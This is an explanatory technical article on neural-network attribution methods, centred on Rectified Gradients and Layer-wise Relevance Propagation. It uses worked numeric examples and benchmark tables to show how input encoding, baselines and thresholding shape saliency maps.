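# Rectified Gradients and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation: what they assume about the input and where the assumptions break

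## What does a gradient saliency map show?

Rectified Gradients (RectGrad) and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) are methods for explaining a neural network's individual decisions. When a network labels a photograph "owl", each method gives every pixel a number, called its attribution, for how much the pixel mattered to that label. A heatmap then displays the attributions. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015, and *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) introduced RectGrad.

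A gradient saliency map (vanilla gradient) shows the derivative of the network's output score with respect to each pixel. Rectified Gradients and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation both modify this older, simpler method. They change the rules for propagating the derivative back through the network, and in their common forms they also multiply the result by the pixel's value. Whether that multiplication makes sense depends on what a pixel's value represents and what the reader wants to learn from the map.

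### From pixels to a class score

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit takes the values from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and then adds a constant, the bias term. The result is the unit's pre-activation, z. A nonlinearity turns z into the activation, a, which is the value the unit passes on. The usual nonlinearity in image networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

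a = max(z, 0)

A positive pre-activation goes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero, so the activation of a ReLU unit is never negative. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole network as one nested formula:

f(x) = W^m φ(W^(m−1) φ(… φ(W^1 x + b^1) …) + b^(m−1)) + b^m

Here x is the input, each W holds a layer's weights, each b holds its biases, and φ is the nonlinearity. The formula also covers convolutional layers, because rearranging the image into columns turns a convolution into a matrix multiplication.

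The last layer outputs a score S_c for each class. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Explanations normally start from the score rather than the probability, since the probability of "owl" can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave this reason for using the score when generating images to fit a class.

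### The backward pass

The same paper made the gradient a standard way of explaining image classifiers. Its argument starts from a linear classifier, S_c = w·I + b, where I is the image as a list of pixel values. In this classifier, the size of each weight shows how important its pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the derivatives of S_c at that image. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values of these derivatives and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel.

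Simonyan et al. expected the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object. Combined with a colour-segmentation step, their maps located objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge with a top-5 error of 46.4%, even though the network was trained without object locations. The challenge winner, which was trained with them, had an error of 29.9%. So the maps contain information about position, though the segmentation step also contributed to this result.

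Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one sweep from the score down to the pixels. At a weighted sum it multiplies by the weights. At a ReLU it applies a gate:

g_z = 1(a > 0) · g_a

In this formula, g_a is the derivative of the class score with respect to the unit's activation, and g_z is the derivative with respect to its pre-activation. 1(a > 0) equals 1 if the unit was active and 0 otherwise. Whether the gradient passes through the unit therefore depends only on the forward pass, not on the sign or size of g_a. RectGrad replaces this condition with a different one.

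A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to see the whole procedure. Let x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and let

- unit A have pre-activation 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 = 1, so its activation is 1;
- unit B have pre-activation x₁ − x₂ = −1, so its activation is 0;
- the score be S = 3A + 4B = 3.

The derivative of S with respect to A's activation is 3, and with respect to B's it is 4. A is on and B is off, so backpropagation keeps the 3 and replaces the 4 with zero. Multiplying by A's weights gives 3 × 2 = 6 for x₁ and 3 × (−1) = −3 for x₂. As long as A stays on and B stays off, the network is exactly the linear function S = 6x₁ − 3x₂ + 3, and the saliency map consists of the coefficients of x₁ and x₂.

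### Sensitivity and contribution

A coefficient says what would happen to the score if the input changed a little. That is sensitivity. It is easy to confuse with contribution, the part of the present score that an input accounts for. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two with a linear model of an investor's capital in ten years:

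C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar is better put into the second, whatever the investor already owns. If the investor had put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the final capital would be 115,000 dollars, with 105,000 from the first and 10,000 from the second. (The paper prints the last figure as 1,000, a slip, since the total is only correct with 10,000.) The second investment has the larger gradient, but the first contributes more to the final capital, and both rankings are correct.

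The second calculation is gradient × input, which multiplies each input value by its gradient:

attribution of x_i = x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Measuring how much an input contributed requires comparing the case at hand with one in which the input is absent, and some value, called the baseline, must stand for "absent". Multiplying the gradient by the input implicitly sets the baseline to zero. With a baseline x′, the factor would be (x_i − x′_i).

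Zero is a natural baseline for money, but not the only one. Suppose 95,000 dollars of the first investment was an inheritance that the investor could not have placed elsewhere. With 95,000 as its baseline, the first investment contributed 1.05 × 5,000 = 5,250 dollars. The second still contributed 10,000, so it now ranks higher, although the gradients are unchanged. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list common baselines, including the all-zeros vector, the population mean, a sample from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. They conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that authors should report theirs.

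The products are exact in a linear model but not in a network with ReLUs, as the two-unit example shows. Gradient × input gives x₂ the value −3 × 2 = −6, which predicts that setting x₂ to zero would raise the score by 6. It actually raises the score by 10, from 3 to 13, because A grows and B switches on. The products also don't add up to the score of 3, since 6 × 1 − 3 × 2 = 0. The missing 3 is A's bias term of 1 times A's output weight of 3. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) addresses this gap by supplementing the input gradient with a number for each bias term.

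The word "saliency" has more than one meaning in the literature. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on language models, reserves it for gradient × input and its relatives and calls the plain gradient "sensitivity". In that terminology, a saliency map as defined by Simonyan and colleagues shows sensitivity.

### What zero means in an image

An image file typically stores the brightness of each colour channel as a whole number from 0 for black to 255 for full intensity. Engineers usually rescale these numbers before feeding them to a network, and the scale they choose is the input encoding.

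| Input encoding | Black | Mid-grey | White | Colour at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 0 | 127.5 | 255 | black |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | black |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | mid-grey |
| −1 to 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | white |
| 0 to 1, inverted | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | white |

Image classifiers in published work represent pixel values differently. Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, describe the range from −0.5 to 0.5 as typical for ImageNet classifiers. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks for handwritten digits, one with inputs from 0 to 1 and the other with inputs from −1 to 0. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image, so zero in their network meant the average colour at that position in the picture, which need not be a particular grey.

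A network can make the same decisions under any of these encodings, because the first layer's weights and biases can compensate for the change of scale. The picture also looks the same to a person. But the encoding sets the baseline for a method that multiplies by the input, so a preprocessing choice, probably made to help training, also determines what the method treats as "nothing there".

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) present Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a user-specified baseline to the image. For object recognition, they recommend a black image as the baseline because it shows no object and the network's prediction for it is close to zero. This argument is reasonable for a bright object on a dark background, but much less convincing if the evidence is itself black.

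### A one-pixel darkness detector

The smallest network with this property has one pixel and one ReLU:

f(x) = ReLU(1 − x), with x from 0 (black) to 1 (white)

The network detects only darkness. Its weight is −1 and its bias is 1, so it outputs 1 for a black pixel, 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and 0 for a white pixel.

At x = 0 the pre-activation is 1, so the gate is open and the gradient is −1. Brightening the pixel lowers the score one for one, and the gradient describes this sensitivity correctly and completely. The minus sign means that more brightness would count against "dark", not that the pixel's current value does.

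Displays often omit the gradient's sign. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that absolute values gave clearer maps than signed values for ImageNet, possibly because a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones. Absolute values show the detector's black pixel at full strength, whereas a display of only positive gradients would leave it out.

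Calculating a pixel's contribution to the score requires the gradient and a baseline, which is the value that stands for "nothing there". If the baseline is white, the black pixel contributes (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1, which is the entire score. If the baseline is black, the pixel is identical to it and contributes zero.

### Why gradient maps look noisy

The gradient of a large image classifier rarely outlines the object cleanly. Large values are scattered across the background, next to pixels where the gradient is close to zero. Much of the work on modified gradients, including RectGrad, began as an attempt to clean up these maps. By 2019, researchers had proposed three explanations for the scatter.

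**The noise may be accurate**, in that the network really does depend on pixels that look random to a person. Smilkov and colleagues list this possibility first and do not rule it out. Brocki and Chung also leave it open, and would rather any cleaning be done openly, after the map is complete. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) offers a little indirect support. It notes that networks often have sharper and sparser gradients after adversarial training, which is training on inputs altered to fool them. If the same derivative looks cleaner on a different network, some of the noise must come from the network, though this does not establish that the noisy pixels matter to the decision.

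**The gradients are discontinuous.** A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image along a path so short that its two ends looked the same to a human. The network classified the image correctly throughout, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly. SmoothGrad, their remedy, averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) shows that in a plain ReLU network with L layers, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as 1/2^L, until the gradient resembles white noise. With skip connections and batch normalisation, it falls only as about 1/√L. This analysis assumes random weights, before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken as training proceeds. Shattering is therefore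 a plausible but unproven explanation for noisy gradients in a trained classifier. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), on weather forecasting, still gives it as the cause.

**The score saturates.** A feature can be decisive and still have a small gradient, because the score has already levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is one minus the darkness detector. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero and the map is blank. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examines the same flattening in Inception-v3, a large image classifier, by fading a picture in from grey. Saturation explains well why an important region may stay dim, but it is less obvious how it would make an unimportant region bright.

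Kim and colleagues wrote that nobody had rigorously verified any of the three explanations, although a series of methods relied on them. They proposed a fourth, that irrelevant features get through the ReLUs on the forward pass, and designed RectGrad to stop them on the backward pass.

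## How does Rectified Gradients choose what to pass back?

RectGrad passes the gradient back through a ReLU only if the unit's activation, multiplied by the gradient that reaches it, exceeds a threshold. Kim and colleagues based this rule on a claim about what causes noise in saliency maps. They first tested the claim on small networks.

### Background features that get through the ReLUs

Kim and colleagues define noise as a non-zero gradient on the background of an image. A ReLU that is off blocks the gradient, so a background pixel can have a non-zero gradient only if a path of active units, through every layer, connects it to the score. They looked for such units in a small convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of the image. The network classified 32 × 32-pixel photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. They found many background activations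 in every convolutional layer, although they had expected the filters to remove most of the background.

In that sense the cause of the noise is, in their word, "trivial". It is harder to tell whether these activations influence the decision. If they do, the noise is informative, and removing it makes the map less accurate.

To test this, Kim and colleagues made masks separating object from background for 100 correctly classified images, ten per class. They then set background activations in the intermediate layers to zero one at a time, in random order, and tracked the margin between the score of the image's class and the highest of the other nine scores. Averaged over the images and 50 random orders, the margin stayed positive throughout. They concluded that most images kept their class and that the background was largely irrelevant. The average can hide many images that did change class,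 and the experiment has no matching curve for zeroing object activations. It is still direct evidence for the claim, at least in this network.

In another experiment they pasted the same 10 × 10 patch of random pixels into the upper left corner of every training image and trained a new network. Test accuracy hardly changed, at 73.1% against 74.6% before. The patch was useless for telling the classes apart, yet the saliency maps had non-zero gradients on it. (Only the inner 8 × 8 pixels count here, because the filters in the first layer are 3 × 3 and overlap the patch's edge.)

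The patch experiment doesn't refute the idea that the noise is accurate, although Kim and colleagues took these results as doing so. A patch that never varies can't help the network distinguish a cat from a truck, but for the same reason, nothing in training discourages the network from reacting to a change in the patch. The gradient measures that reaction, so it may accurately describe the network's sensitivity even where the patch contributes nothing to the classification.

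Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, attribute the scatter to the network's reliance on fine detail. They trained networks that differed only in how sharply the activation function bends at zero, with ten random seeds for each dataset. On average, the closer the activation function was to a true ReLU, the more abruptly the gradient varied from pixel to pixel. If they are right, a cleaner map describes a smoother substitute for the network. They say methods that remove negative gradients explain such a substitute.

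*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) also attributes the map's appearance to training. It proves that, for two-layer ReLU networks, a regularised form of training related to adversarial training favours classifiers with sparse gradients. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats it as uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method.

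### The algorithm

RectGrad takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

1. Run the image through the network and store the activation a of every unit.
2. Take the gradient of the class score and propagate it downwards. Weighted sums and pooling layers work as in ordinary backpropagation.
3. At each ReLU layer, compute an importance score a · g_a for every unit, where g_a is the gradient that has reached the unit's activation.
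4. Set the threshold τ to the q-th percentile of the importance scores in that layer.
5. Let the gradient through only where the score exceeds the threshold: g_z = 1(a · g_a > τ) · g_a
6. At the input, multiply each pixel value by the gradient that has reached it and replace negative products with zero: attribution of x_i = max(x_i · g_i, 0)

RectGrad replaces the condition a > 0 that ordinary backpropagation uses in step 5 and leaves the rest of the backward pass unchanged. Gradients that meet the new condition keep their full value. But when RectGrad blocks a gradient that backpropagation would have passed, the gradients below that point include only the contributions of the remaining paths, so they are no longer the true derivatives of the class score.

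In the two-unit network from the previous section, the importance scores are 1 × 3 = 3 for unit A and 0 × 4 = 0 for unit B. With any threshold of at least 0 but less than 3, only A passes its gradient on, as in ordinary backpropagation, so the products at the input are again 6 for x₁ and −6 for x₂. The final cut leaves 6 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so x₂, which lowers the score, gets the same attribution as an input with no effect.

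The published code specifies some details that the formula omits. It computes the percentile separately for each image, over all positions and channels of a layer together, and blocks the gradient at units whose scores are at or below the threshold. Kim and colleagues preferred a percentile to a fixed number because a fixed number could stop the gradient entirely. However, this means that q largely determines how many units pass the gradient back. At q = 98, about 2% of the units in each layer do, whether the object fills the picture or occupies one corner.

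RectGrad applies a threshold at every layer. Thresholding only the finished map would be simpler, but Kim and colleagues argue that it would come too late. They compared gradients at successive layers of Inception v4, a large image classifier, and saw that irrelevant regions had fairly small gradients in the upper layers. Each further layer multiplies the gradient again, so the noise can be as large as the signal by the time it reaches the pixels. In a picture of a cigarette lighter, the saliency map gave high values to a uniform background. Thresholding the finished map would keep these values, whereas RectGrad removes the background's gradients in the upper layers, while they are still small.

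### Why activation times gradient

Kim and colleagues considered four conditions for letting a gradient through and compared them on one linear function:

f = a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ + b, at (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) = (3, 2, 1, 0)

The gradients are the coefficients 1, 10, −100 and 1000. With q = 74, only the highest of the four values exceeds the threshold, so each condition keeps only one unit.

| Value compared with the threshold | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ | Unit that passes |
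|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | a₁ |
| Gradient | 1 | 10 | −100 | 1000 | a₄ |
| Absolute value of activation × gradient | 3 | 20 | 100 | 0 | a₃ |
| Activation × gradient | 3 | 20 | −100 | 0 | a₂ |

Ranking units by activation alone would put a₁ first, even though it adds only 3 to the output. If we used the gradient alone, a₄ would come first because its coefficient is 1000, but that coefficient only describes what would happen if a₄ became active. The unit is off, so it adds nothing. The distinction between sensitivity and contribution therefore applies inside the network too, and multiplying activation by gradient measures contribution.

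Choosing between the absolute and the signed product is harder. The output is −77 + b, mainly because of the −100 term. Kim and colleagues had defined the most influential units as those that dominate the output, which by their own account points to a₃. But they chose a₂, because a classifier picks the class with the largest score, so they considered the important units to be those that raise the score. This definition is sensible for finding the evidence in favour of a class, but poor for explaining why its score is low or why a close rival lost.

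The argument extends to deeper networks layer by layer. Suppose the rule has selected the right units in one layer. Near the given image, the output is approximately a linear function of those units, and each of them is a linear function of the activations below. The output is therefore approximately linear in those activations too, so the same reasoning applies one layer down. This step is approximate because it treats the contributions of all excluded units as a constant.

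Kim and colleagues also tried a hybrid that used the signed product at the last layer and the absolute product at every other layer. Judging by eye, they found that its maps missed the distinctive parts of the object or highlighted the background in several ImageNet examples, including a carton and a soup bowl.

### Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution

RectGrad has two predecessors that also discard negative gradients. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced one of them, Deconvolution, in 2014 to show which input pattern activates a given unit. It runs the network's operations in reverse and, as Wang and colleagues describe, applies the ReLU to the signal as it passes back. Max-pooling layers pass on only the largest activation in each small window, so Deconvolution records where that activation was and returns the signal to the same position.

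This last step was a difficulty for Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, who had built a network without pooling layers. They proposed Guided Backpropagation, which does not need the recorded positions. The methods differ in the condition at the ReLU:

| Method | The gradient passes if |
|---|---|
| Saliency map | a > 0 |
| Deconvolution | g_a > 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | a > 0 and g_a > 0 |
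| RectGrad | a · g_a > τ |

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) distinguishes three methods by the information they use to block signals on the way back. Ordinary backpropagation blocks signals based on the forward activations, which depend on the image. Deconvolution blocks them based on the signal coming down from the higher layers. Guided Backpropagation passes a signal back only where the forward activation and the signal from above are both positive.

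With τ = 0, RectGrad gives the same map as Guided Backpropagation × input with negative products cut. The proof takes one line. A ReLU activation is never negative, so the product a · g_a can be positive only if both factors are positive:

1(a · g_a > 0) = 1(a > 0) · 1(g_a > 0)

The right-hand side is Guided Backpropagation's gate. Both methods are the same below and between the ReLUs, so the same gradients reach the pixels, and the final multiplication and cut produce identical maps.

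Reproducing Deconvolution × input requires adding a tiny positive number ε to every activation. Then a + ε is always positive, so (a + ε) · g_a > 0 exactly when g_a > 0. Kim and colleagues say on this basis that RectGrad generalises both methods. This is strictly true of Guided Backpropagation, which corresponds to one value of τ, but no value of τ turns the original rule into Deconvolution, because an inactive unit always scores zero, whatever its gradient.

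Provided that RectGrad's threshold is at least zero, all these rules except the plain gradient use positive-only propagation, which has a known weakness. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that, in a network with random weights and enough filters, Guided Backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain. Kim and colleagues reply that the proof doesn't cover RectGrad, because the product of activation and gradient doesn't follow the normal distribution assumed in the proof and because τ varies between layers. They also report that RectGrad's maps change when images are adversarially altered. Their reply places RectGrad outside the theorem but doesn't establish that it avoids the problem.

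### What happens as q rises

The percentile q is RectGrad's only setting. Kim and colleagues varied it on three ImageNet pictures of a cabbage butterfly.

At q = 0 the maps were incomprehensible, probably because RectGrad then routinely passes gradients through inactive ReLUs, which ordinary backpropagation never does. The threshold at q = 0 is the lowest score in the layer. That score is usually negative, so an inactive unit's score of zero is above the threshold. In the four-unit example, the threshold would be −100, so a₄ would pass on its gradient of 1000 despite being inactive. RectGrad at q = 0 is therefore noisier than ordinary backpropagation, whose noise it was meant to reduce.

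The maps improved dramatically up to q = 20 and then barely changed until q = 80. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because most ReLU activations are zero. When a layer's scores are sorted, a long run of zeros separates the negative scores from the positive ones, and every percentile in this run gives a threshold of zero. q therefore has no effect over most of its range, and RectGrad amounts to Guided Backpropagation × input. Kim and colleagues describe the maps in this range as reconstructing the input image.

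The threshold becomes positive and the map sparser only when q is above 80. Between 80 and 90, the map showed the butterfly along with flowers and grass. Above 95, it narrowed to the spots on the wings, which Kim and colleagues suggest may have mattered most to the decision. This is plausible, but they based it on how the maps look and did not test in this experiment whether the network needs the spots to recognise the butterfly. They used q = 98 for their comparisons with other methods on ImageNet.

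One of two optional adjustments that improve the attribution map, the **padding trick**, deals with the edges of the image. Convolutional layers usually surround their input with a border of zeros so that the output keeps the same size. If zero is an unusual value for that layer, the border can cause high activations, so a zero does not always mean "nothing there". These activations receive high importance scores, and the gradient then flows through the border of the image instead of the object. The trick sets the outermost ring of the gradient to zero before each padded convolution. This could make features next to the edge faint, though Kim and colleagues did not find this to be a serious problem.

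**Proportional redistribution** makes the maps less ragged. In ordinary backpropagation, a max-pooling layer returns the whole gradient to the unit with the largest activation. Proportional redistribution divides it among the units in the window in proportion to their activations. If four units have activations 3, 1, 0 and 0 and the incoming gradient is 8, they receive 8, 0, 0 and 0 under the usual rule and 6, 2, 0 and 0 under the proportional one. Kim and colleagues took the idea from deep Taylor decomposition, a method closely related to LRP.

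### Assumptions about sign and zero

The equivalence with Guided Backpropagation holds only if activations are never negative, and some activation functions let small negative values through. A unit with activation −0.1 and gradient −5 would then have a score of 0.5 and pass its negative gradient on, where Guided Backpropagation would block it. RectGrad would therefore no longer be a stricter version of Guided Backpropagation. Kim and colleagues say that scoring units by importance works with any activation function, and the score can still be interpreted as an estimate of how much the unit adds to the output compared with a value of zero.

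The rule also equates importance with positive contribution at every layer. When the threshold is zero or higher, a unit that lowers the score passes nothing back. The pixels that feed into that unit may still receive gradient along other paths, but the map omits their influence through this unit.

Finally, multiplying by the activation treats zero as the absence of a signal. This is reasonable for a hidden ReLU unit, because a unit at zero sends nothing to the next layer. Step 6 also multiplies by the pixel values, where zero can be black, mid-grey or white depending on the input encoding. Brocki and Chung consider this last multiplication a mistake and propose removing it.

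The cut that follows the multiplication affects dark and bright pixels differently, depending on the encoding. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Kim and colleagues scaled pixel values to the range from −1 to 1, so dark pixels were negative. With a gradient of 2 or −2 the possible results are:

| Pixel value | Gradient | Product | After the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 (dark) | −2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| −0.6 (dark) | 2 | −1.2 | 0 |
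| 0.6 (bright) | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 (bright) | −2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 0 (mid-grey) | 2 or −2 | 0 | 0 |

The cut keeps a pixel if moving it further from mid-grey, by making a dark pixel darker or a bright pixel brighter, would raise the class score. A pixel with a negative value can still be kept, because the product of a negative value and a negative gradient is positive.

If the same pixels are stored on a scale from 0 to 1, no value is negative, so the cut removes every pixel with a negative gradient, including all pixels whose darkness raises the class score. For example, suppose the darkness detector f(x) = ReLU(1 − x) receives a dark grey pixel at x = 0.2. The unit is active and its gradient passes, but the product at the input is 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2, which the cut sets to zero. On the scale from −1 to 1, the same pixel has value −0.6 and gradient −0.5, so its attribution is 0.3.

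Many published RectGrad pictures lack this effect because Kim and colleagues omitted the final cut from their visualisations. They wanted to show that the clean appearance came from the thresholds inside the network.

### Tests against other methods

Kim and colleagues returned to CIFAR-10 for their quantitative measurements, using a small and fairly weak classifier with four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Its error rate was 25.4%, while the best network of Springenberg and colleagues had reached 9.08% on the same dataset five years earlier. Neither result used a training set enlarged by flipping or shifting images.

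Kim and colleagues compared RectGrad with methods including SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which measures how activations differ from those for a reference input. They also thresholded the other methods' finished maps to make the comparison fairer, since RectGrad's maps are sparse.

One test reused the network with the random patch in the corner. Kim and colleagues added up the absolute attributions inside the patch, which should be close to zero for a good method. RectGrad with proportional redistribution gave the lowest total. Plain RectGrad and DeepLIFT also did well, while all the other methods assigned the patch a noticeable amount. This result supports RectGrad more than the theory behind it, since DeepLIFT does about as well without thresholding by importance.

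For the 100 images with masks, they also measured how much attribution fell on the background, and RectGrad had the least. Its maps also had the lowest total variation over the test images, meaning they changed least from one pixel to the next, but a smooth map can still highlight the wrong pixels. The background measure assumes that a good classifier ignores the background. Wang and colleagues mention a well-known model that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. For such a model, an accurate map would do worse on this test than an inaccurate one that highlighted only the animals.

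The most demanding tests, Remove and Retrain (ROAR) and Keep and Retrain (KAR), retrain the network after removing pixels. In ROAR, Kim and colleagues replaced the pixels that a method ranked highest with a constant value, trained new networks on the altered images and measured their accuracy. Accuracy should fall quickly if the method has found the pixels that matter most. KAR replaces the lowest-ranked pixels instead, so accuracy should fall slowly. Without retraining, accuracy might fall only because the network had never seen images with missing pixels. Kim and colleagues removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels and averaged the results of three networks for each combination of method and percentage. The ROAR score is the area under the accuracy curve and the KAR score is the area above it, so lower is better for both.

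| Method | ROAR | KAR | Multiplies by the input or its distance from a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 | yes |
| Gradient × input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5428 | 0.4185 | yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 | no |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 | yes |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 | no |
| Random order | 0.5562 | 0.4438 | |
| Saliency map | 0.5568 | 0.4455 | no |

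RectGrad came first in both tests. In ROAR, it led gradient × input by 0.0023 and even the random order by only 0.0177. With three small networks per setting and no reported error margins, a difference of 0.0023 could easily be chance. In KAR, it led DeepLIFT by 0.0546 and the random order by 0.1056. Networks trained without the pixels that RectGrad ranked lowest averaged roughly 66% accuracy, compared with 56% when the pixels were removed at random. RectGrad was therefore good at identifying unimportant pixels, but hardly better than gradient × input at identifying important ones.

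Part of the KAR result may come from the test itself. If Kim and colleagues thresholded the other methods' maps before ranking the pixels, most pixels in those maps were tied at zero and were removed in an arbitrary order. That would push the other methods towards the random score, where SmoothGrad and the saliency map ended up.

The multiplication by the input may also have helped. The four methods that multiply by the input, or by its distance from a baseline, have the four best KAR scores. Because pixel values run from −1 to 1, multiplying by the input ranks mid-grey pixels low whatever their gradient. If the constant that replaced them was also close to mid-grey, replacing them barely changed the image, and accuracy would have stayed high even if the ranking carried no information about the network. A comparison with Guided Backpropagation × input would have helped to separate the effect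 of the multiplication from that of the positive threshold, because the threshold is all that method lacks relative to RectGrad. The table includes Guided Backpropagation only without the multiplication.

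## How does LRP divide a prediction among the inputs?

LRP divides the class score among the pixels, working backwards one layer at a time. Each unit receives part of the score, called its relevance, and passes it on to the units that feed into it. The relevance that arrives at a pixel is the pixel's attribution.

LRP therefore aims to measure contribution rather than sensitivity. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares the two on a photograph of a scooter. The sensitivity map had large values on the empty street, where a motorbike-like shape would have raised the score, while the LRP map highlighted the scooter.

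### Conservation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define LRP by a constraint instead of a single formula. In every layer, the relevances must add up to the score:

S_c = Σ_j R_j (last hidden layer) = … = Σ_i R_i (pixels)

This requirement is conservation. It holds if every unit passes on exactly as much relevance as it received. Writing R_i←j for the relevance that unit j passes down to unit i, we need

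Σ_i R_i←j = R_j and R_i = Σ_j R_i←j

Conservation doesn't determine each input's share, since giving every pixel an equal share would satisfy it. Bach and colleagues give the counterexample of a linear classifier in which each input's share is proportional to the absolute size of its term. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the score, so no input could count as evidence against the class.

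The formulas that Bach and colleagues propose for neural networks therefore also use proportionality. During the forward pass, unit i contributes z_ij = a_i · w_ij to the pre-activation of unit j. Here w_ij is the weight between the two units and a_i is the activation of unit i, or the pixel value x_i in the first layer. Unit j divides its relevance in proportion to these contributions:

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j, where z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j

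Later work calls this rule LRP-0. If a unit's pre-activation is 10, an input that contributed 4 gets 40% of the unit's relevance, and an input that contributed −2 gets −20%.

The bias term b_j is part of z_j too, but there is no unit below it to receive its share. The inputs together receive only

Σ_i R_i←j = R_j · (1 − b_j / z_j)

In the two-unit network from the first section, unit A's contributions of 2 and −2 cancel, so its bias absorbs the entire score of 3. A negative bias increases the relevance passed to the inputs. If the contributions total 3 and the bias is −1, the inputs receive 1.5 times the unit's relevance.

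Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the bias's share over the inputs if necessary. Otherwise, conservation holds only if we count the bias as an extra input whose relevance never reaches the image. Leaving the bias out of the denominator would also make the inputs' shares add up to R_j, but unit A's denominator would then be 2 − 2 = 0.

### Rules for hidden layers

When a unit's contributions nearly cancel, LRP-0 gives its inputs large shares of opposite sign. If the contributions are 100 and −99, one input gets 100 times the unit's relevance and the other −99 times. Bach and colleagues proposed the ε and αβ rules to control this, and other researchers added more rules. In the table, a superscript + replaces negative values with zero, a superscript − replaces positive values with zero, and the sums run over all inputs of unit j.

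| Rule | Relevance passed from unit j to input i | Treatment of negative contributions |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | z_ij / z_j · R_j | counts them in full |
| LRP-ε | z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j | counts them in full, but passes on less relevance overall |
| LRP-αβ, with α − β = 1 | (α · z_ij⁺ / Σ z_ij⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / Σ z_ij⁻) · R_j | β sets their total share |
| z+ | z_ij⁺ / Σ z_ij⁺ · R_j | discards them |
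| LRP-γ | a_i(w_ij + γw_ij⁺) / Σ a_i(w_ij + γw_ij⁺) · R_j | keeps them, but gives positive ones more weight |

Consider a unit with no bias, contributions of 3 and −2, and a relevance of 3. Its pre-activation is 1.

| Rule | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing −2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 9 | −6 | 3 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 4.5 | −3 | 1.5 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2 and β = 1 | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
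| z+ | 3 | 0 | 3 |

LRP-ε keeps the ratio between the inputs' shares the same but reduces their total, most strongly for units that are barely active. With ε = 1, a unit whose pre-activation is 0.1 passes on about 9% of its relevance, while one at 9 passes on 90%. The stabiliser ε absorbs the rest, much as a bias would, so the rule doesn't conserve relevance exactly.

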